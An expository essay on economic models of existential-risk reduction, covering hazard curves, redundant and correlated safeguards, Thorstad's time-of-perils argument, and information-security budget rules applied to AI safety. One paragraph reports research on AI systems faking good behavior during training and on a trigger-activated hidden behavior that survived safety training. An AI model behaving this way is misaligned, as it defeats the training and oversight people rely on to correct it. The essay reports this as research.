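If this elasticity held at larger budgets, giving up 1 percent of consumption would cut the hazard by about 58 percent, and giving up 5 percent would cut it by almost 99 percent. But 1 percent of consumption is about 16 times the budget Shulman and Thornley considered, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that the estimate does not show the elasticity is constant. The first $400 billion might pay for unusually good projects, such as disease monitoring that catches a pandemic early, and further spending might achieve much less.

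The estimate of β also depends on the baseline risk of 1.85 percent, which comes from educated guesses by the philosopher Toby Ord. Trammell and Aschenbrenner take no position on that level and rely only on the proportional reduction. Someone who trusts the absolute reduction of 0.1 points but thinks the risk is 10 percent would get a β of only about 16. The estimate covers existential risks of all kinds, so using it for AI assumes that money reduces AI risk about as well as it reduces the others.

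Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their argument for convexity holds even if the estimate is off by up to three orders of magnitude. The margin is smaller, because if the same money removed about 1/87 as much risk, β would be about 1 and the argument would fail.

Their simulation uses β = 2, far below this estimate, and this greatly affects the result. In a rough calculation with β = 86.7 and the other parameters unchanged, the planner gives up about 3.5 percent of consumption today, compared with zero in the original simulation. The hazard today is then about 0.005 percent a year and already falling, and the probability of surviving from now on is above 99 percent.

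With a β of 11, the best sacrifice is even larger, about 8 percent of consumption. As in Jones's model, the best safety budget first rises as spending becomes more effective, then falls.

At current world consumption, 3.5 percent is about $2.5 trillion a year. Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this figure is far too low for their purposes, because it leaves out consumption lost to regulation and spending that also serves other goals. Even so, a β near 87 is hard to reconcile with a society that follows the planner's policy. Shulman and Thornley argue that actual policy on existential risk is far from optimal, even for a government that discounts the future at a conventional rate.

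### Having dangerous technology and developing it

In both hazard equations, danger comes from what society produces or can produce, not from the act of inventing it. If technology advances faster along the same path, society therefore spends less time at each dangerous level and sooner becomes rich enough to want safety. In the 2024 simulation, jumping ten years ahead in technology today raises the probability of survival by about 0.7 percentage points.

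Readers questioned this assumption when Aschenbrenner posted the first draft of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019) on the Effective Altruism Forum. One commenter imagined growth stopping for a thousand years. Under the hazard equation, the hazard would stay constant and the chance of extinction would accumulate, but the commenter expected the hazard to drop close to zero because nobody would be inventing dangerous technologies. The commenter suspected that the equation also explained why faster growth compressed the hazard curve into a shorter time without raising its peak.

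An early reply defended the focus on production by arguing that, for example, understanding synthetic biology is not dangerous in itself, but many laboratories producing exotic organisms could be. It acknowledged that AI might be different, because the damage might be done once people know how to build a sufficiently capable system, whether they build one or a hundred.

In a later reply, the writer conceded that the hazard also depends on "experiments that might go wrong" and that the model leaves these out for simplicity. But the writer defended assuming a substantial hazard without growth, because most of the risk now probably comes from existing nuclear weapons, climate instability and similar conditions. The writer guessed that if the current hazard is 1 percent a century, stopping growth might lower it to 0.8 percent. Ord's much higher estimate for the whole century, close to 20 percent,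 mostly reflects technologies he expects people to develop later.

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a related criticism in *High Risk, Low Reward*, which Harris (2023) condenses in *Summary*. Thorstad objects to treating consumption as the cause of risk because he finds technological growth a more plausible source of the worst dangers. The 2024 equation includes the technology level directly, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe it withstands his criticism of the earlier draft.

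They also add a term for the speed of development:

δ = δ̄ A^α Ȧ^ζ x^β,

where Ȧ is the rate at which A increases. Suppose that safety policy is fixed and society moves through a given stretch of technology twice as fast. The hazard is multiplied by 2^ζ, but the exposure lasts half as long, so the cumulative hazard from that stretch changes by a factor of 2^(ζ−1). Faster development is safer if ζ is below 1 and more dangerous if it is above 1. At exactly 1, speed makes no difference, as in a simple "Russian roulette" model that Jones included in his 2016 paper, where each new discovery carries a fixed chance of disaster. Stopping altogether still avoids the later discoveries.

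The threshold is higher when the planner can respond with more safety spending. Once that spending has begun, a brief acceleration lowers the cumulative hazard as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ−1), which is 5 for β = 2 and γ = 1.5. The threshold is this high partly because, in the power law, the factor x^β multiplies the whole hazard, so one sacrifice of consumption protects against every experiment under way. Guarding against two experiments at once therefore requires giving up less consumption than guarding against the same two in sequence. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept this for measures such as monitoring wastewater for new diseases, but not for safety equipment that every laboratory must buy for itself, and they acknowledge that their equation overemphasizes the effect.

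Trammell and Aschenbrenner's December 23, 2025, version gives more prominence to the two sources of risk. In the 2024 abstract, they concluded that acceleration typically raises risk only if policy fails badly or acceleration itself is dangerous. In the new abstract, they write that the rate of technology growth that minimizes cumulative risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth raises consumption and lowers cumulative risk. Gan cites a 2026 version for the distinction between risk that accrues with time and risk that accrues with progress.

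According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, faster growth increases the risk from new technology if the hazard is strictly convex in the rate of experimentation. In that case, the safest growth rate can be finite, but it stays above zero as long as existing technology poses any risk. 2PM concludes that caution belongs in steering rather than braking. That goes further than the paper, because an economy already growing faster than the safest rate would reduce its cumulative risk by slowing down.

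## Redundant safeguards and total risk over time

The power law in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 model gives civilization a chance of lasting indefinitely, because the hazard eventually falls fast enough to keep the cumulative hazard finite. Whether a given curve allows this depends on its shape and on how fast safety spending grows. Fixing a path for spending separates the two effects.

### Adding up the hazard

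Let M be yearly safety spending, and suppose that technology stays as it is. The exponential curve is then δ₀e^(−aM), where a is the effectiveness of spending, and the power law is KM^(−η). (The letter x returns below as the share of output that society consumes.)

If M stays constant, so does the hazard. Whatever curve relates the two, a constant hazard above zero adds up without limit over time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this with a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard may have been much lower then, but humanity would have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs again, and if this happened enough times, a catastrophe would presumably occur.

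If M grows linearly, by m a year, the hazard on an exponential curve falls by the same percentage every year, and the cumulative hazard is finite, equal to today's hazard divided by a × m. On a power law, the hazard eventually falls in proportion to t^(−η), so the cumulative hazard is finite only if the elasticity η is greater than 1, far above the 0.3 used in Aschenbrenner's 2019 simulation.

If M grows exponentially at rate g, any positive elasticity η keeps the cumulative hazard finite. Under the power law, the hazard falls at rate ηg, so the cumulative hazard is today's hazard divided by ηg. Under the exponential curve, the hazard falls faster. The logistic curve gives the same results as the exponential because the two are similar at large budgets. With a permanent floor of r, no spending path keeps the cumulative hazard finite, because it is at least rt after t years.

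Suppose the hazard is 0.1 percent a year at today's budget of $100 billion, and 1 percent more spending would lower it by 0.5 percent. An exponential curve and a power law can both fit these figures. The table gives the chance of survival on each curve if the budget stays constant, grows by $2 billion a year or grows by 2 percent a year. The last row uses the exponential curve, but treats a tenth of today's hazard, or 0.01 percent a year, as a floor that spending cannot reduce.

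| Curve | Budget | 1,000 years (%) | 10,000 years (%) | Forever (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | Constant | 37 | below 0.01 | 0 |
| Exponential | Grows by $2 billion a year | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Power law | Grows by $2 billion a year | 70 | 27 | 0 |
| Exponential | Grows by 2% a year | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Power law | Grows by 2% a year | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Exponential with floor | Grows by 2% a year | 87 | 35 | 0 |

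The last column can mislead anyone who cares about a shorter period. Over a thousand years, the floor lowers the chance of survival by only eight or nine percentage points.

Spending also cannot grow by 2 percent a year forever. In *High risk, low reward*, David Thorstad calculates that growth of 2.1 percent a year would raise world GDP per person from $12,000 to more than 10^100 dollars within 110 centuries. But most of the cumulative hazard comes early. Under the power law, if the budget stopped growing after 500 years, the hazard would stay at about 0.0007 percent a year, and the average wait for a catastrophe would be roughly 150,000 years. Catastrophe would eventually be certain, but civilization would probably survive for many times the length of recorded history.

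Technology can also change the result if it adds danger. In an example by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, the hazard is a technology level of (1+t)^k multiplied by a safety factor of (1+t)^(−2), which falls on a fixed schedule. The cumulative hazard is finite if k is below 1 and infinite if k is 1 or more. Faster progress can therefore make lasting survival impossible when safety policy does not respond to it.

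### Independent safeguards

When a planner chooses the spending, policy does respond. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose their main curve, δ̄A^α x^β, for clarity. It is a power law in x, the share of output consumed. In an appendix, they derive another curve from an account of how safety works.

Suppose that each unit of consumption would cause a catastrophe with probability p in a given period if nobody guarded against it. One unit of safety goods provides one safeguard, which fails with probability q. A catastrophe requires every safeguard to fail, so with n independent safeguards, the probability falls to pq^n. A society with technology level A produces Ax units of consumption and A(1−x) units of safety goods, which gives it (1−x)/x safeguards for each unit of consumption. Adding up the danger from all units, and leaving out a scaling constant, gives the hazard

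δ = A x e^(−b(1−x)/x), where b = −ln q.

The hazard falls exponentially with the number of safeguards per unit of consumption. If consumption doubles, society has to double its safety goods to keep that ratio constant. This form suits equipment that every laboratory needs for itself, which the main model handles badly.

The table compares this curve with the power law for β = 2, holding technology fixed and assuming that each safeguard fails half the time.

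| Share consumed (%) | Safeguards per unit | Hazard left with safeguards (%) | Hazard left on power law (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 50 | 1 | 25 | 25 |
| 25 | 3 | 3.1 | 6.3 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.02 | 1 |

The curves separate at low consumption because the elasticity of the hazard with respect to the share consumed, x, is constant only on the power law, where cutting x by 1 percent always lowers the hazard by about 2 percent. On the redundancy curve, the elasticity is 1 + b/x, which grows without limit as x falls.

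As in the main model, the planner spends nothing on safety at first, and the hazard rises with technology. Once spending begins, the planner balances the gain from consumption against the expected loss:

C^(1−γ) = (1 + b/x)δv.

This is the earlier condition with 1 + b/x in place of β. Now substitute Ax for C, insert the formula for δ and take logarithms. The logarithm of A grows by g every year, while v approaches a constant and the remaining terms in x change slowly. In the long run, b/x is therefore close to γgt, so

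x ≈ b/(γgt).

The share consumed falls in proportion to 1/t, whereas under the power law it falls exponentially. With Trammell and Aschenbrenner's values of γ = 1.5 and g = 2 percent, and safeguards that fail half the time, the planner raises the number of safeguards per unit of consumption by one about every 23 years.

Growing output raises the hazard by g a year, and the added safeguards lower it by γg, so the hazard falls at g(γ−1), or 1 percent a year. Under the power law, it falls at g(γ−1)(β−α)/(β+γ−1), or 0.4 percent a year with α = 1 and β = 2. With redundant safeguards, consumption growth approaches 2 percent a year, compared with 0.8 percent under the power law. Trammell and Aschenbrenner explain that each proportional cut in the hazard requires giving up less consumption, and that the planner spends what is saved partly on consumption and partly on more safety.

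Indefinite survival is possible under both curves because an exponentially falling hazard adds up to a finite total. If the hazard starts at 0.1 percent a year and falls by 0.4 percent a year, the cumulative hazard is 0.25, and the chance of surviving indefinitely is 78 percent. If it falls by 1 percent a year, the cumulative hazard is 0.1 and the chance is 90 percent.

The difference matters more if technology grows as a power of time, t^k, instead of exponentially. With γ = 1.5, survival requires consumption to grow faster than t². If risk follows the power law, consumption grows two-fifths as fast as technology, so k must exceed 5. With redundant safeguards, consumption grows nearly as fast as technology, so any k above 2 is enough.

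### Safeguards that fail together

Multiplying the failure probabilities is correct only if the safeguards fail independently. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the two extremes for ten safeguards that each fail 10 percent of the time. All ten fail once in ten billion cases if the failures are independent, but 10 percent of the time if the failures always coincide, in which case nine of the safeguards add no protection.

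Even a small chance that all safeguards fail from a shared cause removes most of the benefit of adding more. Suppose that each safeguard fails 10 percent of the time, but that 1 percent of the time a shared cause, such as a false assumption behind all of them, disables every safeguard at once. Two safeguards then fail together 1.8 percent of the time and ten fail together 1 percent of the time, so adding an eleventh barely reduces the risk.

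If z is the probability of a shared failure, the hazard becomes

δ = A x [z + (1−z)e^(−b(1−x)/x)].

With many safeguards, the exponential term vanishes and leaves zAx, which is z times consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a hazard of this kind, δ = Ax, as an example in which the planner's policy gives no chance of lasting survival. Only lower consumption can reduce such a hazard. The planner eventually stops consumption growth at the level where more consumption is no longer worth the danger, and the hazard stays constant. In the model, any fixed z above zero has this effect.

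Dung and Mai offer some evidence that AI safeguards share weaknesses. They compare seven methods of making AI systems behave as intended with seven conditions under which such methods might fail. Three of the methods are cheap and fit current practice: training on human ratings, training on ratings from another AI, and training a strong model under a weaker supervisor. Dung and Mai find five weaknesses in training on human ratings, and all five also affect the other two. One is that a system might learn early on to fake good behavior. They also cite an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which several standard training methods together failed to remove a hidden behavior set off by a specific trigger.

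Dung and Mai describe their comparison as exploratory. It covers what could go wrong but not how often failures would coincide, so it doesn't give a numerical value for z, although it makes zero hard to believe. They recommend prioritizing methods that fail for different reasons, sometimes even over more reliable methods that fail when the others do. In the model, this corresponds to spending money to lower z. If consumption grows by 2 percent a year, z must fall by more than 2 percent a year for the hazard to decline exponentially.

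### What a permanent floor does to the future

In another appendix, Trammell and Aschenbrenner extend their results to a wide class of hazard curves. They assume that the hazard approaches zero as society devotes all its output to safety, which rules out a permanent floor above zero. They include unavoidable natural disasters in the discount rate ρ, so their survival probabilities cover only human-caused catastrophes. This omission matters little for natural risks, since they cite an estimate by Andrew Snyder-Beattie and colleagues that the natural hazard is below 1 in 870,000 a year.

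A floor from human technology could be much higher. If a society enjoys a constant flow of utility u and faces a permanent hazard r, the value of its future is

∫ e^(−(ρ+r)t) u dt = u/(ρ+r).

Jones's one-time risk floor leaves the value of the future unchanged, but a permanent floor reduces it every year. The reduction is larger at lower discount rates. At a discount rate of 2 percent, a floor of 0.1 percent a year lowers the value from 50u to about 48u. At a discount rate of 0.1 percent, the same floor halves it, from 1,000u to 500u. For a planner who does not discount, the floor lowers the value from infinity to 1,000u.

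A planner with a conventional discount rate therefore behaves almost the same with or without a small floor. Adding the floor r to the discount rate ρ in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model slightly lowers the value of the future, but the removable part of the hazard still falls at the same long-run rate. Two societies could follow nearly identical safety policies even though the one without a floor has a good chance of lasting indefinitely and the one with a floor is certain to end.

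### Thorstad's argument about lasting risk

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that high existential risk makes reducing it less valuable if the risk lasts. The argument concerns people who give future generations full weight, many of whom believe that the risk is high and conclude that reducing it is enormously valuable.

In his simplest model, which he takes from Toby Ord, each century of human life is worth v and carries the same risk r of extinction. The future is worth v(1−r)/r, which is 4v at a risk of 20 percent a century and 999v at 0.1 percent. Now suppose that someone lowers this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Survival is worth v/r, counting the current century and everything after it. The product is

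fr × v/r = fv.

Cutting this century's risk by a given fraction is worth the same whatever the risk per century, r. Halving a 20 percent risk is worth as much as halving a 2 percent risk, and even removing this century's entire risk is worth only v, the value of one century of human life. If an action instead lowers the risk by a fixed number of percentage points, it is worth less when r is higher. One percentage point is worth 0.5v when the risk is 2 percent and 0.05v when it is 20 percent.

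Thorstad then relaxes the assumptions. Lowering the risk in every century by a tenth, from 20 percent to 18 percent, is still worth only five-ninths of v. If the value of a century grows in proportion to time, lowering this century's risk alone by a tenth is worth 0.5v when the risk per century is 20 percent and 50v when it is 0.2 percent.

The result changes most if the risk is high now but will soon fall, an idea Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis. The table gives his values for a 10 percent cut in this century's risk, measured in centuries of human life, assuming a risk of 20 percent a century during the perilous period.

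| Later risk per century | 2 perilous centuries | 10 perilous centuries | 50 perilous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Reducing risk has a very high value only if the perilous period is short and the risk afterward is very low. Thorstad doubts that pessimists can justify expecting both. He regards Aschenbrenner's growth model as one of the best arguments for this expectation, but he objects that safety work can create new dangers. For example, technology that deflects asteroids away from Earth could also direct them toward it. He adds that free-riding among countries may leave actual policy well short of the planner's. Thorstad also criticizes calculations that ignore background risk in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023). Background risk includes dangers that a given safety measure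 leaves in place, such as a permanent floor on risk.

If the hazard can keep falling toward zero, the length of the perilous period matters less than the table suggests. In the table, the risk stays at 20 percent a century until the period ends, so the chance of surviving fifty centuries is about 1 in 70,000. On Trammell and Aschenbrenner's curves, the hazard rises at first but keeps declining once safety spending is under way. Starting from 0.1 percent a year, the hazard takes about 1,150 years to fall to 0.001 percent if it declines by 0.4 percent each year, and about 460 years if it declines by 1 percent. Even with the slower decline, the chance of lasting survival is 78 percent when the decline begins, because most of the remaining danger comes in the first few centuries.

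Other replies rely on uncertainty about future risk. *Space settlement and the time of perils* (Rendall 2024) accepted that removing particular risks one by one would not solve the problem. A post the following week, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, questioned the assumption that risk is constant, because the dangers of superintelligent AI might end once humanity survives its arrival, and such AI might be impossible. Rendall also thinks there is a 5 or 10 percent chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival, perhaps a benevolent AI or the settlement of space.

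Averaging the chance of survival over different possible hazards supports this reply. The Stern Review, a British government report on climate change, used an extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year, while the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought it was at least ten times too high. If 0.1 percent and 0.01 percent are equally likely, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 18 percent. With a constant hazard at their average, 0.055 percent, that chance would be only 0.4 percent. In the same way, a 10 percent chance that the hazard has no floor and falls fast enough leaves some chance of lasting survival, even if a permanent floor is far more likely.

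By Thorstad's own figures, even a small chance of safety makes cutting risk worth much more. Suppose the risk per century is 20 percent, with a 10 percent chance that it falls to 0.01 percent after two centuries and otherwise stays the same. A 10 percent cut in this century's risk is then worth about 16 centuries of human life, compared with 0.1 centuries if the high risk is certain to last. But the gain depends on safety coming soon. If the risk stays at 20 percent for fifty centuries first, the cut is worth 0.1 centuries even when safety is certain to follow.

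*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2025) makes a similar case based on the possible size of the future population, which it puts at around 10^52 people. When a commenter asked Rendall why the probability of reaching safety should be 5 percent and not 0.5 or 50 percent, Rendall called the figure a subjective judgment but was fairly confident that 0.5 percent was too low.

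## Logistic curves: information security models and budgets that jump

The exponential curve, the power laws and the redundancy curve all have diminishing returns, so a planner who finds a budget where marginal benefit equals marginal cost has found the best one. On a logistic curve, the first dollars spent reduce risk only slightly, and returns rise to a peak before falling. Economists who study information security have worked out how this changes the budget, because a company deciding how much to spend on protecting its data faces a smaller version of the planner's problem.

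### The 37 percent rule

Much of this work builds on the model in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb 2002), which Krutilla et al. (2021) call foundational. A company holds some information, such as a customer list. An attack comes with probability t and costs the company λ if it succeeds. The *vulnerability* v is the chance that an attack succeeds when the company spends nothing extra on security, so the expected loss without extra spending is E = vtλ. Spending an extra x lowers that chance to S(x, v), the *breach probability*. The company chooses x to minimize the sum of x and the remaining expected loss.

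Gordon and Loeb assume that security spending has diminishing returns and can bring the breach probability as close to zero as the company likes. They examine two families of curves:

S = v/(αx + 1)^β and S = v^(αx+1),

where α and β measure the effectiveness of spending and β is at least 1. The first is a power law, shifted so that the risk stays finite at zero spending. The second is an exponential, since v^(αx+1) equals ve^(−α|ln v|x). In both families, the best budget never exceeds 1/e of the expected loss, or about 37 percent.

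The rule is easiest to derive for a plain exponential, S = ve^(−αx). The company minimizes

x + Ee^(−αx).

Setting the derivative to zero gives αEe^(−αx) = 1. The best budget is therefore ln(αE)/α if αE is above 1, and zero otherwise. As a share of the expected loss, it is

x/E = ln(αE)/(αE).

The company spends a share ln(y)/y of the expected loss, where y = αE. This share peaks at 1/e, or 37 percent, when y = e, and the remaining risk is then another 37 percent of the expected loss. Beyond that point, the share falls as spending becomes more effective, to 23 percent when y is 10 and 5 percent when y is 100. The peak comes at αx = 1, which is also where Jones's budget stops rising with effectiveness.

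For the shifted power law, the limit is (β/(β+1))^(β+1) of the expected loss, which is 25 percent when β is 1 and approaches 37 percent as β grows. In one of Gordon and Loeb's examples, β is 1, α is 0.00001 per dollar and the expected loss is $400,000. The best budget is then $100,000, which equals the 25 percent limit.

In the second family, the effectiveness of spending, α|ln v|, shrinks toward zero as the vulnerability v approaches 1. Extremely vulnerable information is therefore hardly worth protecting, even though it is in greater danger, because money does little to reduce that danger. With the same α and a potential loss of $400,000, the company should spend money only if v is between roughly 0.1 and 0.7.

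Gordon and Loeb did not intend their model for catastrophic losses or public assets. It assumes that the company cares only about its average loss, which is unrealistic when a loss could ruin the company. But the 37 percent rule also applies to the planner of the earlier sections if E is the willingness to pay to eliminate the risk, valued at the marginal utility of someone who spends nothing on safety. Marginal utility rises as the planner gives up consumption, which can only lower the budget further.

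The rule offers a quick check on a recommended budget because it limits spending to at most 37 percent of the value of eliminating all the removable risk. Before the units are matched, Jones's baseline budget is about 2.6 times the full value.

### Which curves obey the rule

Gordon and Loeb left open whether every curve with diminishing returns obeys the rule. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, showed that some do not. The counterexample is

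S = v(1 − x/b)^k,

where b is the cost of removing the threat completely. Suppose that k is 2 and that b equals the expected loss. The best budget is then half the expected loss, and a quarter of the risk remains. As k falls toward 1, the highest justifiable budget approaches 100 percent of the expected loss. The curve is then nearly a straight line, so later dollars buy almost as much as the first ones, and the company keeps spending until the threat is almost gone.

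Willemson's formula is the same as Trammell and Aschenbrenner's power law in the share of income consumed, with b equal to total income and k equal to their β. With β = 2, as in their simulation, optimal spending is at most 50 percent of the expected loss. With β = 86.7, the limit is 37.0 percent, barely above 1/e, because the curve is then almost exponential at any reasonable budget.

*Coordination in Network Security Games* (Lelarge, 2012) shows that the 37 percent rule holds whenever the curve is *log-convex*, meaning that each extra dollar removes no larger a fraction of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. An exponential curve just meets this condition because the fraction stays constant. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) credits Yuliy Baryshnikov with finding the same result independently.

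The proof starts at the best budget x, where the last dollar removes exactly one dollar of expected loss. If the remaining expected loss is R, that dollar removes a fraction 1/R of it. On a log-convex curve, every earlier dollar removed at least as large a fraction, so the expected loss without spending was at least Re^(x/R). The budget is therefore at most (x/R)e^(−x/R) of the original expected loss. Since ye^(−y) is never greater than 1/e, the budget is at most 1/e of that loss.

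Lelarge also describes a situation that produces log-convex curves. A company chooses from a list of protections, each of which has a price and multiplies the risk by some factor. If the protections work independently and the company can buy fractions of them, it starts with the ones that cut the risk by the largest percentage per dollar. Later dollars then remove smaller fractions of the remaining risk.

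A logistic curve violates Lelarge's condition everywhere because the fraction of the remaining risk that an extra unit of spending removes, r(1 − δ/D), grows as the risk δ falls. Even a logistic curve that starts at its midpoint, and so has diminishing returns throughout, can justify a budget of 45 percent of the expected loss.

### Hausken's logistic breach function

In 2006, Kjell Hausken replaced Gordon and Loeb's assumption of diminishing returns with several alternatives, including a logistic curve. Willemson credits Hausken with the first counterexamples to the 37 percent rule. A logistic breach function that equals v at zero spending can be written as

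S = v/(1 + γ(e^(rx) − 1)),

where r is the steepness and γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is below one-half, returns rise at first and peak when x reaches ln((1−γ)/γ)/r. A smaller γ puts the peak further away.

Hausken found that a company facing a logistic curve should spend nothing when its vulnerability is low. At some intermediate vulnerability, the best budget jumps to a substantial amount, then rises more and more slowly. In Gordon and Loeb's work, the best budget can also be zero at low vulnerability, but it grows from zero without a jump.

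The jump is larger if returns are constant or keep increasing until the risk is gone. Hausken found that the best budget then jumps from zero to the maximum, because a company that gains from the first part of the protection gains at least as much from the rest. Hausken also constructed a family with diminishing returns in which the budget rises at an increasing rate with vulnerability, up to a limit. Extremely vulnerable information should then get the most protection, the opposite of what Gordon and Loeb's second family implies.

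A budget can satisfy the first-order condition and still have a negative net benefit, in which case the company would do better to spend nothing. Hausken thanks Martin Loeb in a note for pointing this out.

### Why the budget jumps

For example, suppose that spending x percent of GDP leaves a share 1/(1 + e^(x−5)) of the risk, and that the expected loss from the full risk is 8 percent of GDP. (At zero spending the share is 0.993, so the expected loss is slightly below 8 percent.) The planner chooses x to minimize the sum of spending and the remaining expected loss.

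| Spending (% of GDP) | Risk remaining (%) | Loss avoided by the next dollar | Spending plus remaining loss (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.3 | $0.05 | 7.95 |
| 2 | 95.3 | $0.36 | 9.62 |
| 3.24 | 85.4 | $1.00 | 10.07 |
| 5 | 50.0 | $2.00 | 9.00 |
| 6.76 | 14.6 | $1.00 | 7.93 |
| 8 | 4.7 | $0.36 | 8.38 |
| 10 | 0.7 | $0.05 | 10.05 |

One more dollar of spending avoids exactly one dollar of loss at two budgets, 3.24 and 6.76 percent of GDP. The lower budget is worse than any nearby one because the planner spends the unproductive early dollars but stops before the productive ones. The higher budget is better than any nearby one, but it beats spending nothing by only about 0.01 percent of GDP.

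If the expected loss is slightly smaller, spending nothing is better. The next table gives the upper solution to the first-order condition and the best budget for several sizes of the danger.

| Expected loss (% of GDP) | Upper solution (% of GDP) | Best budget (% of GDP) | Best budget as share of expected loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 7.9 | 6.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 85 |
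| 10 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 71 |
| 20 | 7.9 | 7.9 | 39 |
| 80 | 9.4 | 9.4 | 12 |

The best budget jumps from zero to about 6.8 percent when the expected loss reaches 7.99 percent of GDP. Beyond that point, a danger ten times as large raises the budget by less than half. The budget therefore depends much more on whether the expected loss is 7 or 9 percent of GDP than on whether it is 20 or 80 percent.

Checking whether the first dollar is worth spending gives the wrong answer for a wide range of expected losses. In this example, the first dollar is worth spending only when the expected loss exceeds about 150 percent of GDP. A planner who raised the budget in small steps and stopped at the first step that didn't pay for itself would spend nothing on dangers nearly twenty times as large as the one that justifies a budget of 6.8 percent.

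Compromise can also be costly. When the expected loss is 8 percent of GDP, spending nothing and spending 6.8 percent of GDP are almost equally good, but splitting the difference at 3.4 percent costs about 2 percent of GDP more than either.

The logistic curve behaves much like an exponential curve with a fixed cost. Suppose society has to spend 5 percent of GDP before safety work has any effect, and each further 1 percent then cuts the risk by a factor of e. The best budget jumps from zero to 7.1 percent when the expected loss reaches 8.1 percent, close to the logistic result. Gordon and Loeb similarly found that a fixed cost F raises the best total budget by F as long as protection is still worthwhile, and that a large enough F makes it best to spend nothing. They stress that the 37 percent rule assumes the company already has some security staff and equipment.

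The S shape matters only if society has not yet passed the point where returns peak. Beyond that point, returns diminish and the best budget changes smoothly with the size of the danger.

The example values every dollar of consumption equally. If marginal utility is instead c^(−2), as in Jones's model, large budgets reduce welfare slightly more, so the threshold rises to an expected loss of about 8.6 percent of GDP, and the budget jumps to about 6.7 percent.

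### Are returns to AI safety S-shaped?

One argument for a logistic curve comes from *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a fictional dialogue by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group. An investor in a drone company hopes that some extra work will raise the project's chance of being secure from 0 to 10 percent. A security expert replies that such work multiplies the odds of success instead of adding percentage points. If the odds against success are 1,000,000 to 1, a fivefold improvement only brings them to 200,000 to 1, and the chance of success still rounds to zero. The same fivefold improvement in the odds would raise a 15 percent chance to 47 percent.

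If each extra dollar multiplies the odds by the same factor, the probability follows a logistic curve in spending. But the dialogue is about effort and skill, and the drone company's main problem is a leader who does not understand security. When a company lacks judgment, more money may not improve its odds at a steady rate, or at all.

The expert also argues that a company cannot add security to a finished product, because every part exposed to an attacker has to be robust. This is a reason to expect low early returns. Suppose a system has ten openings, an attacker can try all of them, and each attempt works half the time. The attacker succeeds 99.9 percent of the time. Closing five openings lowers this only to 96.9 percent and closing nine lowers it to 50 percent, so closing the last one reduces the risk about as much as closing the other nine. With redundant safeguards, by contrast, an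 attacker has to get past all of them, so the first safeguard removes the most risk.

The pattern with ten openings also depends on how one measures the risk. Each closure lowers the cumulative hazard by ln 2, but the probability of a breach barely falls at first because it starts close to 1.

The curve can also be S-shaped when spending has diminishing returns in reducing the hazard. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the cumulative hazard. If H declines exponentially with spending, the marginal return is proportional to He^(−H), which peaks at H = 1, where the probability is 63 percent. Two people who agree on how spending affects the hazard can therefore disagree about the shape of the curve. If one thinks a catastrophe is 95 percent likely without safety spending, the marginal return rises until the risk falls to 63 percent and then diminishes. If the other puts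 the risk at 10 percent, returns diminish from the first dollar.

Another argument is that small teams cannot do much. *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps* makes this argument for the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a grantmaker that supports AI safety research. The post describes well over $1 million a year as "arguably a minimum viable scale" for the fund's work, since $1 million pays for roughly ten person-years. That may be a good reason for donors to avoid giving a little to many such funds. It has little bearing on a national budget, since the $100 billion a year that Jones discusses is 100,000 times as large. A threshold that matters at that scale would have to come from something much more expensive, such as a monitoring system that must cover every large data center.

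The argument against an S shape is that safety work consists of many small projects, each useful on its own. If so, a planner can fund the most productive ones first, and returns diminish for the reason Lelarge gives. But the planner has less freedom to choose the order when projects depend on one another. For example, a test for dangerous behavior is useless without a way to act on its results.

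Shulman and Thornley's estimate that giving up about 0.06 percent of consumption removes at least 5 percent of existential risk is also evidence against a late peak in marginal returns. On the example's logistic curve, spending 0.06 percent of GDP removes only 0.04 percent of the risk, more than a hundred times less. Anyone who accepts the estimate for AI has to assume that increasing returns, if there are any, occur either at much smaller budgets or after some cheap early gains.

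### Safety in models of an AI race

Some models of competition between AI developers use a curve that looks logistic but need not have increasing returns. In Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, each developer divides its computing power between making its system perform better and making it safer. The level of safety is

s = AX^α p^(−θ),

where X is the computing power spent on safety, p is performance, A is the productivity of safety work, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. The chance that the developer does not cause a disaster is s/(1+s), so s is the odds of a safe outcome.

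With performance held fixed, the chance of disaster is 1/(1 + kX^α), where X is safety spending and k is a constant. This is a logistic function of the logarithm of spending, so doubling spending always multiplies the odds of safety by 2^α. If the function were logistic in spending itself, each additional dollar would multiply the odds by the same factor.

The curve is S-shaped in spending itself only if α is above 1. Marginal returns then rise until the chance of a safe outcome reaches (α−1)/(2α) and fall after that. When α is 2, the turning point is 25 percent. If α is 1 or less, marginal returns diminish from the start, and if α is below 1, they are infinite at zero spending. Jensen and colleagues set α to 0.5 in an example, so their curve there has no S shape and no jump of the kind Hausken found.

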